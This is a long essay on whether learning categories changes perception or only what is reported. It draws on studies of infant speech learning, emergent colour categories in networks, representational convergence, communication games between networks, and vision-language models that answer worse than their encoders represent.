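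Burnston's argument is vulnerable when it is applied to new combinations of familiar features. Suppose pine martens always have either large ears and a long tail or small ears and a short tail, while stone martens have the other two combinations. A learner who could perceive ears and tails could understand this rule before being able to see the species at a glance, even though the rule describes the new category exactly and uses only familiar features. Burnston could reply that the rule only helps the learner sort examples, and that learning to see the species still takes practice. But then "specific enough" seems to mean that a belief must already have the format of a perceptual representation, a requirement hardly any belief could meet.

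The argument also concerns beliefs, while the strong and intermediate theses concern categories. Burnston accepts that labels can guide perceptual learning by indicating which examples to group. In Goldstone's experiment, this grouping was enough to determine whether people became more sensitive to brightness. Even if every label is only a causal precursor, acquiring a category can change what a learner discriminates.

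#### The case from expertise

Stokes (2023), in *Précis of Thinking and Perceiving*, argues that thinking improves perceiving. His evidence is that experts such as radiologists, birdwatchers and fingerprint examiners respond quickly and often automatically, move their eyes differently from novices, and have advantages in visual short-term memory. Their performance also shares behavioural and neural markers with face recognition, which is clearly perceptual. Stokes concludes that at least part of their expertise is perceptual.

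He then argues that concepts help produce it. Experts' success varies with how finely they have learned the concepts of their field, and exposure alone is often not enough. Their skills also tend not to transfer to equally complex tasks in other fields.

The evidence that expertise is perceptual is stronger than the evidence that concepts cause it. Birdwatchers who learn finer concepts also get more practice distinguishing similar birds, usually with someone to correct them. The failure to transfer does not favour concepts either, since the X-ray novices' skill did not carry over from bright dots to dark ones even though the concept was the same. An experimenter could isolate the contribution of thought by training two groups on the same labelled X-rays for the same number of hours and teaching only one of them the anatomy and the causes of disease.

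Part of the disagreement is about attention. Stokes uses the example of *Where's Waldo?*, in which readers search crowded drawings for a man in a striped shirt. Red and white stripes stand out to someone who knows what Waldo looks like. Stokes counts selective attention as part of perception, so he concludes that knowledge has affected perception directly. Burnston holds that attention to the right things gives perception something to learn from but does not determine what it learns. Both accounts fit the reader who finds Waldo, and both allow that readers who have never heard of him can see the stripes.

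### Learning to hear "r" and "l"

Studies of how infants perceive speech can test the effects of far more exposure than a laboratory can give. At six to eight months, American and Japanese infants are about equally good at telling the "r" in "rock" from the "l" in "lock". By ten to twelve months, the American infants are better. Japanese does not contrast these sounds, so a natural explanation is that infants have learned the consonants and vowels of their language and now hear speech in terms of them.

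Schatz, Feldman and colleagues (2021), in *Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories*, tested whether exposure could produce the difference without those categories. For both English and Japanese, they trained one model on about 19.5 hours of recordings of people reading aloud and another on about 9 hours of spontaneous speech. Nobody marked where one sound ended and the next began, or which sounds were the same.

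Every 10 milliseconds, a program summarised the sound as a list of 39 numbers, *x*, that described how its energy was spread across frequencies and how this was changing. Each model then looked for bell-shaped clusters in these lists. If cluster *k* has share *π*ₖ of the sounds and *N*ₖ(*x*) is its bell curve, the probability that *x* came from that cluster is

*p*ₖ(*x*) = *π*ₖ*N*ₖ(*x*) / Σⱼ *π*ⱼ*N*ⱼ(*x*)

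The model represented each moment of speech by the full list of these probabilities, so a sound could belong partly to several clusters.

Schatz and colleagues measured discrimination with the *ABX test*. They took two recordings of one speech sound, A and X, and one recording of another sound, B. The model made an error if its representation of X was closer to B than to A. Chance performance is an error rate of 50 per cent. The test uses only the distances between the model's representations, so the model doesn't need to label the sounds.

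Schatz and colleagues tested models on 1,295 pairs of sounds, and 81.7 per cent of the pairs were easier to tell apart for the model trained on the matching language. The English models were much better than the Japanese models at telling "r" from "l", and this gap appeared reliably after only one hour of training speech. As a control, the researchers used the sounds that begin "wet" and "yet", for which they expected no gap between the English and Japanese models.

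The clusters did not correspond to consonants and vowels. There were 10 to 20 times as many clusters as the language has phonemes, the sounds that distinguish its words. On average, a cluster stayed active for about a quarter as long as a phoneme lasts. When one speaker repeated a word ten times, the sound in the middle of the word fell into about two clusters, and with ten speakers, about three. A system trained with phoneme labels reliably put the ten repetitions by one speaker into a single category.

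A model can therefore discriminate "r" from "l" without treating either as a single kind. The strong thesis requires categories of "r" and "l". The clusters don't meet that requirement, though a defender of the thesis could still call them categories because they are groupings of a sort.

The system trained on phoneme labels showed a larger gap between the languages, which suggests that categories can add to the effect of exposure. But that system also differed in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

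#### When categories might arrive

In *Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?*, Feldman, Goldwater and colleagues (2021) argue that infants may first learn a perceptual space suited to speech and divide it into categories only later. In a simple version of this idea, a learner has to compress sounds that vary in two ways into a single number. If the sounds of its language vary widely in one way and only slightly in the other, it loses the least information by keeping track of the first. It then becomes worse at telling apart sounds that differ only in the second way, although it has not grouped any sounds into categories.

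This account predicts that changes in discrimination can appear before the usual signs of categories, and Feldman and colleagues think the evidence from children fits. Discrimination changes a great deal in the first year, but the boundaries at which children switch from one label to another keep sharpening between the ages of three and seven, and sometimes later. The peak in discrimination at a boundary, which label training produces in networks, also sharpens during childhood, but there is little convincing evidence that it does so in infancy.

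English-learning babies of one and four months do show such a peak for the timing difference between sounds like "b" and "p". But other animals have it too, so it may reflect an unlearned feature of hearing. Feldman and colleagues show that a difference between infants from two language backgrounds is weak evidence for early category learning, though they do not claim to have refuted it.

#### Exposure depends on what the learner does with it

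*Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (Räsänen, 2026) reviews models that learn from unlabelled speech by predicting hidden or future parts of it. According to *The Learning Objective Governs Perceptual Narrowing* (Yoo, 2026), this research has reproduced infants' advantage with their native language but not their declining ability to discriminate foreign sounds.

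Even the native advantage is not universal. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) describes earlier work in which two widely used models, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, showed no effect of their training language after learning from clean recordings. Another type of model became worse at discriminating foreign sounds when it learned from clean speech, but not from noisy recordings of adults talking to children. Schatz and colleagues used high-quality recordings of adults, so their result may not apply to what infants hear.

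Yoo kept the recordings and the network the same and changed only the training task. Both versions were trained, without labels, on about 11 hours of English spoken to children. One learned to reconstruct hidden stretches of sound, while the other learned to pick out the next moment of sound from a set of alternatives. The table gives the percentage of ABX tests that each version passed using its first layer, and the percentage passed using the raw sound.

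| Representation | English sounds | Mandarin sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sound, no network | 73.3% | 73.1% |
| After learning to reconstruct | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| After learning to predict | 74.2% | 75.8% |

After training, the reconstructing network scored worse on Mandarin than the raw sound did, and the predicting network scored better. The predicting network outperformed the reconstructing one in all ten repetitions. A network can do better than the raw sound because the ABX test measures relative distances, and training can make one difference larger relative to others.

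The networks and effects were small, so the results may not apply to larger models. Yoo also tried several other training objectives, mostly with only one or a few runs each, and none reproduced the pattern seen in infants, where English discrimination improves and Mandarin discrimination worsens. But the experiment shows that exposure and categories are not the only possible explanations for differences in perception. Two learners can hear the same speech without labels and still differ in what they discriminate because they used what they heard for different purposes.

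### Categories that nobody labelled

A network can also acquire categories that its trainers never mention. De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, looked for colour categories in a network that had learned to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in photographs. They froze its weights, replaced its readout, and trained the new one to name the colour of a printed word, using examples from only a few narrow bands of the colour spectrum. They then tested it on colours from the whole spectrum.

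Suppose two neighbouring bands are centred on hues *t*₁ and *t*₂. If the network represents hue as a smooth scale, the boundary between the two answers should lie near

(*t*₁ + *t*₂)/2

and moving both bands a little should move the boundary by the same amount. If the network already groups colours, the boundary should stay where it is. De Vries and colleagues trained 900 readouts with four to nine colour classes and gradually shifted bands. Many boundaries hardly moved, and together they divided the spectrum into about seven regions.

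The boundaries were not perfectly stable. The results overlapped by 74 per cent with a simulation of fixed categories and by 48 per cent with one in which the boundaries moved with the bands. De Vries and colleagues also searched from scratch for sets of seven boundaries that made colours easiest to group. Nearly all the boundaries fell in the same places, except the one between green and turquoise. When ten people matched colours on a tablet, 1,225 times each, their boundaries largely agreed with the network's.

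Exposure alone may not explain these categories. The network was trained with object labels, though not colour labels, and colour helps to identify many objects. Learning the label "strawberry" can lead a network to treat various reds alike, even without a label for red.

De Vries and colleagues tested whether the colours in the photographs could explain the result by training the same kind of network to tell natural scenes from man-made ones in the same collection. This network also showed some stable boundaries, but they did not divide the spectrum in a human-like way, so the colours alone cannot explain the result. However, the scene network learned two labels instead of 1,000, so the difference may have come from the number of labels and not from learning about objects in particular. The untrained network that Bowers and colleagues pointed to also showed some of the effect, which suggests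 that the architecture is partly responsible.

*Throwing light on black boxes* (López-Rubio, 2020) discusses similar findings about objects. Networks that learned only to classify scenes, such as dining rooms and airports, developed individual units that responded to chairs, tables, trees or aeroplanes. Networks trained to generate pictures of scenes also had such units. When experimenters switched one on, its object could appear in the picture, with the surroundings adjusted to match. The network often failed to produce an object in an absurd place, such as a door in the sky. These interventions show that the generating networks use the units.

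López-Rubio concludes that categories like "chair" and "tree" are naturally present in collections of images and do not depend on human knowledge. The first claim is plausible, since a chair's legs and seat occur together in picture after picture, but the second is too strong. Detecting chairs helps a network predict the label "dining room", even though the person who wrote that label did not mention chairs. People also chose which scenes to photograph and which units to interpret, and a search for units that match human categories will miss units that match none. López-Rubio himself notes that some other architectures learn to recognise or generate scenes without developing such categories, so the images alone do not determine whether a network represents chairs in this way.

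#### Learning with no labels at all

Self-supervised networks learn without labels. *Exploring internal representations of self-supervised networks* (2025) reports that one such network learned to separate pairs of everyday object categories from only a few labelled examples, and that clusters in its representations corresponded well to broader categories taken from English. The labelled examples trained only the final classifier, so the network's representations had made these kinds of object easy to separate before it received any labels. This is evidence against the claim that a learner must acquire a category before it can tell that kind of object from others.

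Even without labels, the training method can affect which differences a network learns to ignore. Some self-supervised networks learn to represent two versions of a picture as similarly as possible. If the trainer makes the second version by randomly changing the colours in the first, a network can lower its loss by ignoring colour, including the colour of a marten's throat. It might then confuse the two species, although it has seen thousands of each and nobody has put them in the same category. If the alterations left colour unchanged, ignoring it would not lower the loss in this way.

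### Do different networks arrive at the same representation?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that networks are coming to represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when their architectures, training objectives and kinds of data differ, and that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Huh and colleagues treat pictures and text as projections of the same underlying world, so they think a network that models either one well enough should recover the same structure. They expect larger models and more varied data and tasks to drive the convergence.

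Two networks may use different numbers to represent a picture, so experimenters cannot simply compare the lists entry by entry. A common method is to compare neighbours. For each of *n* pictures, they find the *k* pictures with the most similar representations in network A, and do the same in network B. The score is the average share of neighbours that both networks pick:

score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)| / *k*

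where *N*ᴬ(*i*) and *N*ᴮ(*i*) are the two sets of neighbours for picture *i*. A score of 1 means that the networks agree on every neighbour. With 1,000 pictures and *k* = 10, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) uses this as its main measure to examine whether the hypothesis extends to networks that predict the results of actions. The paper also discusses *model stitching*, a more demanding test in which experimenters connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and check whether the combined network still works.

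A high score leaves room for exactly the kind of difference that divides the theses. Suppose the 1,000 pictures include ten pine martens and ten stone martens. Both marten learners place every marten closer to the other martens than to anything else. The species learner also puts each species in its own cluster, while the size learner mixes the two at random. For any marten, the two networks will on average share

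10 × 10/19 ≈ 5.3

of its ten nearest neighbours. Their score on these pictures is about 0.53, more than fifty times the chance level, although one network separates the species perfectly and the other doesn't separate them at all.

Similarity measures can also make networks look more alike than they are. Some test how well a linear formula converts one representation into another. If a representation has 512 entries and the test includes only 500 pictures, such a formula can usually fit perfectly even when the entries are random numbers. Experimenters can catch this by checking the formula on new pictures. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that different measures give inconsistent results, and asks how far a network's depth, width and type of input bias them. It also reports that researchers have not agreed on what the networks are supposed to be converging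 to. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that researchers also use similarity measures to choose networks for new tasks and to compare networks with brains, so a misleading measure would cause problems there too.

The score depends on the test pictures as well as the networks. Networks that agree about ordinary photographs may disagree about other inputs, as they did about the metamers Feather and colleagues made. Agreement on photographs may therefore show only that the networks have picked up the same strong regularities, not that they ignore the same things.

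#### Which tasks produce convergence

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) offers a more specific explanation of when networks should converge. What matters, on this account, is that their tasks together cover the underlying structure of the data. The martens show what this requires. Describe each animal by its size *z*₁ and its throat colour *z*₂, and suppose that every task depends on a weighted sum

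*a*₁*z*₁ + *a*₂*z*₂

If all of a learner's tasks have *a*₂ = 0, they depend only on size, and it can do them perfectly without representing throat colour. If it has two tasks with different ratios of *a*₁ to *a*₂, it must represent both size and colour. Two learners with quite different tasks can therefore end up with the same information, provided each set of tasks is varied enough.

This explanation helps reconcile the convergence hypothesis with the experiments on labels. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis is about increasingly large and general models, so it can hold even if learners with one narrow task, such as the size learner and Yoo's small speech networks, diverge. The explanation also makes the hypothesis less surprising, since a learner with enough different tasks will eventually need most of the distinctions that other learners need.

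### How much the data settle

Churchland claimed that people with the same senses could learn to observe the world through indefinitely many different systems of concepts. Convergence among networks does little to refute this, because Huh and colleagues compare the representations that networks form, while Churchland's fallback position is about how perceivers who have the same sensations interpret them.

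Learners that share a representation can still categorize it in many different ways. If it contains ten distinct clusters, a learner can keep them all separate, combine them all, or group them in any way in between, which gives 115,975 possible systems of categories without splitting a single cluster. Some of Churchland's systems even use the same groupings. People who believe in caloric group the same kettles together as we do, and disagree with us only about what those kettles have in common. Convergence in how networks represent kettles, however strong, would not settle that disagreement.

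Churchland was probably right about how many systems are possible, but the data make some of them much easier to learn than others, so a learner is far more likely to arrive at those. People who had seen the cartoon creatures learned categories faster when the categories followed the correlations between features, and self-supervised networks need only a few examples to learn many everyday kinds.

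Before a learner is given any categories, the data limit what it can discriminate and make some differences more prominent than others. Which differences the learner keeps also depends on its architecture and on the task it performs on the data, even when the data have no labels.

A third marten learner, which had seen the same photographs without labels, might or might not therefore be able to tell the species apart. It would be most likely to succeed if throat colour went together with other visible differences, such as nose colour, and if its training task rewarded attention to colour. If it succeeded, lessons in species could still make the difference easier to perceive, but they would not have created the ability to perceive it.

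## Whether communication changes perception or only report

The weak thesis should do best when a learner acquires its categories in order to communicate, since the purpose of a message is to report something. Researchers agree that categories affect reports but dispute whether they affect *only* reports. To test this, an experimenter has to look for changes earlier in the system.

### A game of describing objects

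In *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks to communicate about pictures, each showing a geometric object in a room. The object had one of four colours, four sizes and four shapes, giving 64 types. Its orientation and the colours of the floor and walls also varied, but they didn't matter.

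In each round, a *sender* network saw a picture of a target object and produced a message of three symbols from a vocabulary of four. A *receiver* network then saw a picture of the same type of object, usually a different one, along with two pictures of other types. The receiver used the message to pick one of the three, and both networks earned a reward if it picked the target. The symbols meant nothing at first, so the networks had to develop a language.

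Three symbols from a vocabulary of four give 4³ = 64 possible messages, one for each type. But the game doesn't require that many distinctions. If the messages revealed only colour, a receiver that guessed among the pictures of the right colour would succeed about 78 per cent of the time. With two of the three attributes, it would succeed about 95 per cent. The networks could therefore do well with languages that emphasised different attributes.

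Each network had a vision module, which turned a picture into a representation, and a language module, which produced or interpreted messages. Before the game, Ohmer and colleagues trained every vision module to classify the 64 types. They gave some modules a bias by altering the labels. For a tiny red cylinder, the usual target is 1 for that type and 0 for all others. To create a bias towards colour, they used

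target = 0.4 × (its own type) + 0.6 × (average of the other 15 red types)

which gives each of the other red types a target of 0.04. Red objects then had similar representations, although the module still classified more than 97 per cent of new pictures correctly.

Ohmer and colleagues measured a module's bias toward an attribute by comparing the similarities among its representations with those expected if only that attribute mattered. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a module with ordinary labels scored 0.63 for colour, 0.10 for size and 0.06 for shape. It already emphasised colour, perhaps because the network receives a picture as amounts of red, green and blue.

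#### With vision frozen

In the first experiments, only the language modules could learn. The languages took on the biases of the vision modules. Ohmer and colleagues measured how much the messages *M* revealed about an attribute *A* with

*E* = 1 − *H*(*A*|*M*)/*H*(*A*)

where *H*(*A*) is the uncertainty about the attribute before the message and *H*(*A*|*M*) is what remains afterwards. When both networks had a bias towards the same attribute, *E* averaged 0.87 for that attribute and 0.47 for the others. The sender's bias had more influence than the receiver's. Pairs whose vision emphasised all three attributes did best, winning 96.8 per cent of test rounds, against 95.9 per cent for pairs with ordinary vision and 91.4 to 93.9 per cent for pairs biased towards one attribute.

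The weak thesis is true of these networks by construction, because learning the language could not change their vision. The networks also show that a message may reveal little about what its sender can discriminate. A module biased towards size could still classify objects by colour almost perfectly, but the messages based on it carried much less information about colour than about size.

#### With vision free to learn

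Ohmer and colleagues then let the vision modules learn during the game. In one version, a receiver with ordinary vision learned the fixed language of a trained sender. When the messages were mostly about size, the receiver's representations emphasised size more and colour less, and became more like the sender's. The same thing happened when both networks learned and developed a language from scratch. Neither network had access to the other's representations, so the bias must have passed between them through the game.

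Playing the game also made the representations reflect all three attributes better. The overall match rose from 0.44 before the game to an average of 0.52 in receivers that learned a fixed language, 0.54 in receivers that developed one with a partner, and slightly more in senders. A partner biased towards shape, the attribute that ordinary vision had represented worst, helped most.

This is evidence that communication changes more than report, since the representation that changed comes before the message. But the changes were in similarity, and the representations of two shapes can become less similar in a network that could already distinguish them perfectly. Ohmer and colleagues also measured a late layer, just before the classifier's readout, so earlier layers may have changed much less.

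The experiment could not test the strong thesis. Every vision module had learned all 64 types before the game, so no type was new to the networks. Classification training also continued while they played, which would have counteracted any loss of a learned type.

A control experiment without the continued training comes a little closer. The networks still came to emphasise whatever the messages were about, even more strongly than before, but their representations reflected shape less well than they had, and the overall match no longer rose. Communication may therefore weaken a distinction that the messages leave out if nothing else requires it, though a weaker match does not show that the networks could no longer tell the shapes apart. To test whether communication can make a new kind perceivable, an experimenter could teach the vision modules only colours and sizes, probe how well they already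 separate the shapes, and then have them play a game in which shape matters.

Ohmer and colleagues think their results probably overestimate the effect of language on human perception. People also use vision to move around and handle things, so their visual systems have to keep information irrelevant to naming.

#### An effect between seeing and saying

Labels might also change how a system represents meaning, which is neither perception nor report. *A deep learning account of how language affects thought* (2021) describes a network with visual layers that had learned from photographs without labels. A semantic layer above them learned to represent what each object means, and a final layer learned its name. A number *β* set the importance of naming relative to meaning. As *β* rose from 0 to 10, learning 1,000 specific labels pushed the semantic representations of different kinds further apart.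 Broad labels such as "dog" instead brought together the representations of things that shared a label.

If people are built this way, learning the names of breeds could change how someone thinks about dogs without changing how dogs look. Taken literally, the weak thesis would then be false, because categories would affect thought as well as description. Its defenders could easily accept that, since they mainly want to deny that categories change perception.

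### Language supervision and the visual cortex

In *Language modulates vision*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used three image networks to look for an influence of language on the human brain. The networks had the same architecture but different training. MoCo had learned from pictures alone, ResNet-50 from pictures with category labels, and the vision part of CLIP from pictures with captions.

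Chen and colleagues compared these networks with brain scans of four groups: 26 people who named pictures aloud, 32 deaf people who named the same pictures in Chinese Sign Language, 33 people who looked at grey pictures of fruit and vegetables and judged whether each was typically red in real life, and three people who looked at pictures of 720 kinds of object. For each group, they compared the similarities between objects in each network with the similarities between the same objects in the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that is important for recognising objects.

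In all four groups, CLIP explained part of the brain's pattern that the other two networks did not. The effect was stronger in the left hemisphere, where most people process language. ResNet-50 improved on MoCo in three of the groups, with no consistent difference between the hemispheres.

This comparison alone cannot show that language shaped the brain. CLIP learned from far more pictures than most networks do, and Chen and colleagues mention earlier work in which a CLIP-style network's advantage shrank when it was compared with a network without language that had learned from the same pictures. Captions also reflect facts that people can learn without words. For example, people can learn that hammers go with hands by watching someone use a hammer, without reading sentences that mention both.

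#### What the causal claim rests on

Chen and colleagues therefore tested 33 stroke patients, who did the task with fruit and vegetables. They measured how intact the nerve fibres were between the left visual region and the left angular gyrus, an area involved in language. Patients with more intact fibres had brain patterns that resembled CLIP more (a correlation of 0.41) and MoCo less (−0.50), after allowing for the total amount of damage. The corresponding fibres in the right hemisphere showed no such correlation. We would expect these results if the language system influences visual cortex through the left-hemisphere fibres.

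The evidence is still correlational because the strokes occurred naturally rather than being randomly assigned. With 33 patients, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.41 runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.66. The correlation for CLIP in the right-hemisphere control was −0.12, with an interval from about −0.45 to 0.24. These intervals overlap, so the difference between the hemispheres is less certain than the two correlations suggest. Chen and colleagues also examined connections to five other language areas and found no significant effects.

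Even if the causal claim is right, it is about patterns of brain activity and does not show any difference in what the patients could tell apart. The scans register changes over seconds, so they may include activity from after the patients perceived the object, when they were trying to remember its colour. Chen and colleagues accept that the effects on behaviour need further study.

Chen and colleagues suggest two ways the damage could have had its effect. The language system may influence visual cortex while a person is looking, which would resemble synchronic penetration, or visual cortex may have reorganised in the months after the stroke. Either would be a problem for the weak thesis if the affected activity is perceptual. But they also write that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for the activity of this region during perception. Monkeys have much of the same organisation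 there without language, so words cannot be what makes most objects perceivable.

### Words for colours

Russian has separate everyday words for lighter and darker blue, while English uses "blue" for both. Winawer and colleagues (2007) reported that this difference affects how people discriminate colours. *A deep learning account of how language affects thought* describes this effect, along with similar findings by Roberson and colleagues (2008), as categorical distortions in colour perception that depend on the observer's language. The result challenges the weak thesis because it concerns how people discriminate colours, not just how they name them.

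Speakers of different languages also differ in other ways, so it helps to know whether learning can produce such an effect. Ohmer and colleagues cite an experiment by Özgen and Davies (2002) in which people learned new colour categories through a perceptual task. Their colour discrimination then showed category effects similar to those of natural colour categories. This makes it more plausible that learning causes the effect, but the effect may come from the categories rather than the words. Colour categories can develop without colour words, as they did in the object-recognition network that de Vries and colleagues studied.

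Later work has found limits to the effect. Chen and colleagues list Martinovic and colleagues (2020) among those who have challenged how robust the findings on colour and language are. Ohmer and colleagues, citing Witzel and Gegenfurtner (2015), report that category effects appear only in observers who have not been trained on a colour discrimination task. They add that the effects sometimes appear only when there are verbal cues.

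These limits count against the strong thesis. If practice can remove a disadvantage within a category, the category did not determine which differences the person could perceive. English speakers can also tell pale blue from navy blue, although a defender of the strong thesis could reply that they have categories for these colours without single words for them.

Choosing between the other two theses is harder. A verbal cue might sharpen perception of the colours, or it might only influence the decision about whether they match. Chen and colleagues, citing Maier and Abdel Rahman (2019), say that researchers cannot determine whether the effects, when they do occur, arise in perception or in some other process. The colour experiments give the intermediate thesis some support, but a defender of the weak thesis can still attribute the effects to judgement.

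#### Eighty-one languages

Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, compared how 81 languages relate 196 basic concepts to one another. They used two language models that had learned from text in many languages. For each language, they entered the word for each concept and recorded the model's representation of it. They then measured which concepts had similar representations. If *ρ* is the correlation between the similarities in two languages, the difference between the languages is

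*d* = 1 − *ρ*

so *d* is 0 if both order the similarities in exactly the same way and about 1 if the orderings are unrelated.

In one model, *d* averaged 0.91 over all the concepts, equivalent to a correlation of only 0.09. It was lower for a "socio-cultural" group (0.87), which included colours, numbers and tools, than for nature and motion (0.92). The second model showed the same contrast. Some of the disagreement between languages may come from the models. Wang and colleagues had to leave out Javanese, for example, because more than half of its valid representations were duplicates.

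This evidence is about relations among words in models of text. No people took part, and the models had no pictures. If a language had separate words for pine martens and stone martens, the models could represent those words differently even if the language's speakers saw the animals exactly as everyone else does. The results would therefore be compatible with any of the three theses.

Wang and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They distinguish having the same perceptual access to the world from organising meanings in the same way, and they note that how people name things doesn't always match how similar they judge them to be without words. Their results predict that speakers of different languages will agree more about how socio-cultural concepts are related than about how concepts of nature and motion are related. Confirming this prediction would be evidence about how people organise concepts,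 but not about which stimuli they can tell apart.

### When a model's answers are worse than its vision

In the opposite case, a system registers a difference but fails to report it. A *vision-language model* answers questions about pictures in words. Typically, a vision encoder represents the picture, a *projector* converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use, and the language model produces the answer.

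Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tested encoders and answers separately. They connected each of four encoders to the same language model and kept the encoders' weights frozen. One task used a picture with one dot on it and a second picture of the same scene with four dots, labelled A to D. The goal was to find which of the four dots marked the same point as the dot in the first picture.

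To test the encoder alone, Fu and colleagues took its representation *u* of the place under the first dot and its representation *v* of the place under each of the others. They chose the option with the highest similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*)/(‖*u*‖‖*v*‖)

To test the whole model, they asked it in words which letter was correct. They then repeated the question with a blank picture to find out how it answered without visual evidence. The table gives the results for DINOv2, the encoder trained on pictures without labels or captions.

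| Task | Encoder read directly | Whole model's answers | Answers with a blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Corresponding parts of two objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Nearer of two objects | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Matching art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

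The models' answers were worse than the direct readings on every task, and sometimes no better than answers given without a picture. The models favoured some letters over others, and mostly favoured the same ones when the picture was blank. The direct test of depth required a trained readout, but the other direct tests needed no training.

In the odd-one-out task, Fu and colleagues took the encoder's answer to be the picture whose representation was least like the others. An experimenter could do the same with the marten learners. If someone attached a language model to the size learner and asked it to pick the odd marten out, a wrong answer would not show that the learner's vision had missed the throat.

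Fu and colleagues then looked for the cause. Direct readings still worked on the representations inside the projector and most of the language model's layers, so the information was still there. They tried adding up to ten trainable entries to the prompt, in case its wording was at fault, but this helped only a little. On most tasks, retraining the language model helped more than retraining the encoder or the projector. The main problem therefore seems to have been how the language model used the visual information.

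The answers also gave a misleading ranking of the encoders' vision. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks when Fu and colleagues read the encoders directly, but it did not produce the best answers on any task.

#### Similar gaps elsewhere

Researchers had already found such gaps in simpler pictures. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports that models did badly on questions about two circles and about how often two lines cross. Yet linear probes on the encoders of two small models solved both tasks with at least 99.47 per cent accuracy. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports a similar gap for the slant of textured surfaces. A probe on the visual representations explained 98.8 per cent of the variation in one measure of slant, while the model's answers were poor. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) examined two models and three visual attributes, and found that poor use of visual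 information was a greater source of error than poor encoding.

Expectations can partly explain a model's wrong answers. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures altered so that the correct count of something differed from the familiar one. In 49.8 per cent of the cases where a smaller model wrongly gave the familiar count, a probe of a middle layer gave the correct count a probability above 50 per cent. For a larger model, the figure was 62.5 per cent. In later layers, the familiar count became dominant.

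This resembles Fodor's account of the Müller-Lyer lines, in which knowledge corrects a false appearance, except that here the model's general knowledge overrides a correct one.

#### Do names close the gap?

In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that vision-language models do badly when they have no word for what they see. They asked models to match shapes across two pictures. Some shapes had familiar names, such as "star", and others were random squiggles. The small model Qwen3-VL-2B matched 54.1 per cent of the named shapes and 29.0 per cent of the squiggles, where guessing would give 25 per cent. When the matches were read directly from the model's representations, the scores were 100 per cent for named shapes and 74.2 per cent for squiggles.

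When the model could reason in words before answering, its accuracy on named shapes rose to 97.3 per cent, but its accuracy on squiggles stayed near chance. In a larger model from the same family, reasoning in words lowered accuracy on squiggles from 57.1 to 37.7 per cent. The larger model often described the squiggles incorrectly and then relied on those descriptions.

Shahgir and colleagues next trained Qwen3-VL-2B to name the squiggles, using single pictures so that it got no practice in matching shapes across two pictures. Its accuracy rose from 29.0 per cent to 62.8 per cent with random strings as names, 70.2 per cent with human names and 86.0 per cent with the names of ordinary objects. The gain seems to fit the weak thesis very well, since a name lets the model report a difference that its representation already contained, but the training also changed the model's weights and so may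 have changed the representation. Accuracy with object names was higher than that of the direct readings before training.

The model could also learn the task without names. When Shahgir and colleagues trained it to match squiggles directly, it matched 98.7 per cent of new squiggles of the same complexity, and it did very well on simple mazes, which it had never practised on.

#### Where the comparison goes missing

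The direct readings give the encoder an advantage because the experimenter tells the program where to look. Zhang (2026) points out in *Seen but Unsaid* that the model has to find the shapes for itself. In the squiggle task, the matching shapes are also exact copies, so comparing the raw pixels would work just as well. A perfect score for a direct reading may therefore be weak evidence of what the model has represented.

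Zhang used a fairer test, in which a probe received only the representation at the position where the model produces its answer. The larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered correctly for 41 per cent of the squiggles, while the probe was right for 64 per cent and the direct reading for 100 per cent. The gap between the probe and the answers differed by only 1.8 percentage points between squiggles and named shapes. Both the probe and the answers did better with named shapes, so having a name already helped before the model turned its representation into a letter.

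For the squiggles, then, the model compared the shapes but did not use the result. Zhang tested this by removing the signal that the probe relied on, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. For corresponding parts of real objects, the model failed at an earlier step. The representations of the two pictures contained the information, but the model compared them only weakly, and the probe at the answer position was no more accurate than the model's answers.

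Zhang traced the comparison to a small set of *attention heads*, the components of the language model that pass information from one position to another. Training only these heads, which contain 0.02 per cent of the model's parameters, raised accuracy on corresponding parts by 25 to 28 percentage points. Zhang did not retrain the encoder, so the encoder must already have supplied enough information for the better answers.

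Whether the original failure was perceptual depends on what counts as the perceiver. The encoder had registered both parts, so its perception was not the limit. But the model as a whole had barely compared them, and a system that cannot compare two things cannot use their difference to pick the odd one out. The squiggles are a clearer case of a limit on report but not on perception.

#### When a probe fails

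*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses probes at every layer to distinguish "perceptual" failures, in which the encoder does not represent the information, from "extraction" failures, in which the language model does not use it. A successful probe can rule out a perceptual failure, at least on the permissive conception of representation. An unsuccessful probe is much weaker evidence for a perceptual failure, as *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) acknowledges about its own probes.

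Sometimes a model's answers are more accurate than the probes. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) lists five visual concepts on which the model was right at least 93 per cent of the time, while simple probes reached at most 67 per cent. Several concerned small parts of a person, such as the hair. The probes averaged over the whole region, which may have diluted the few entries that mattered.

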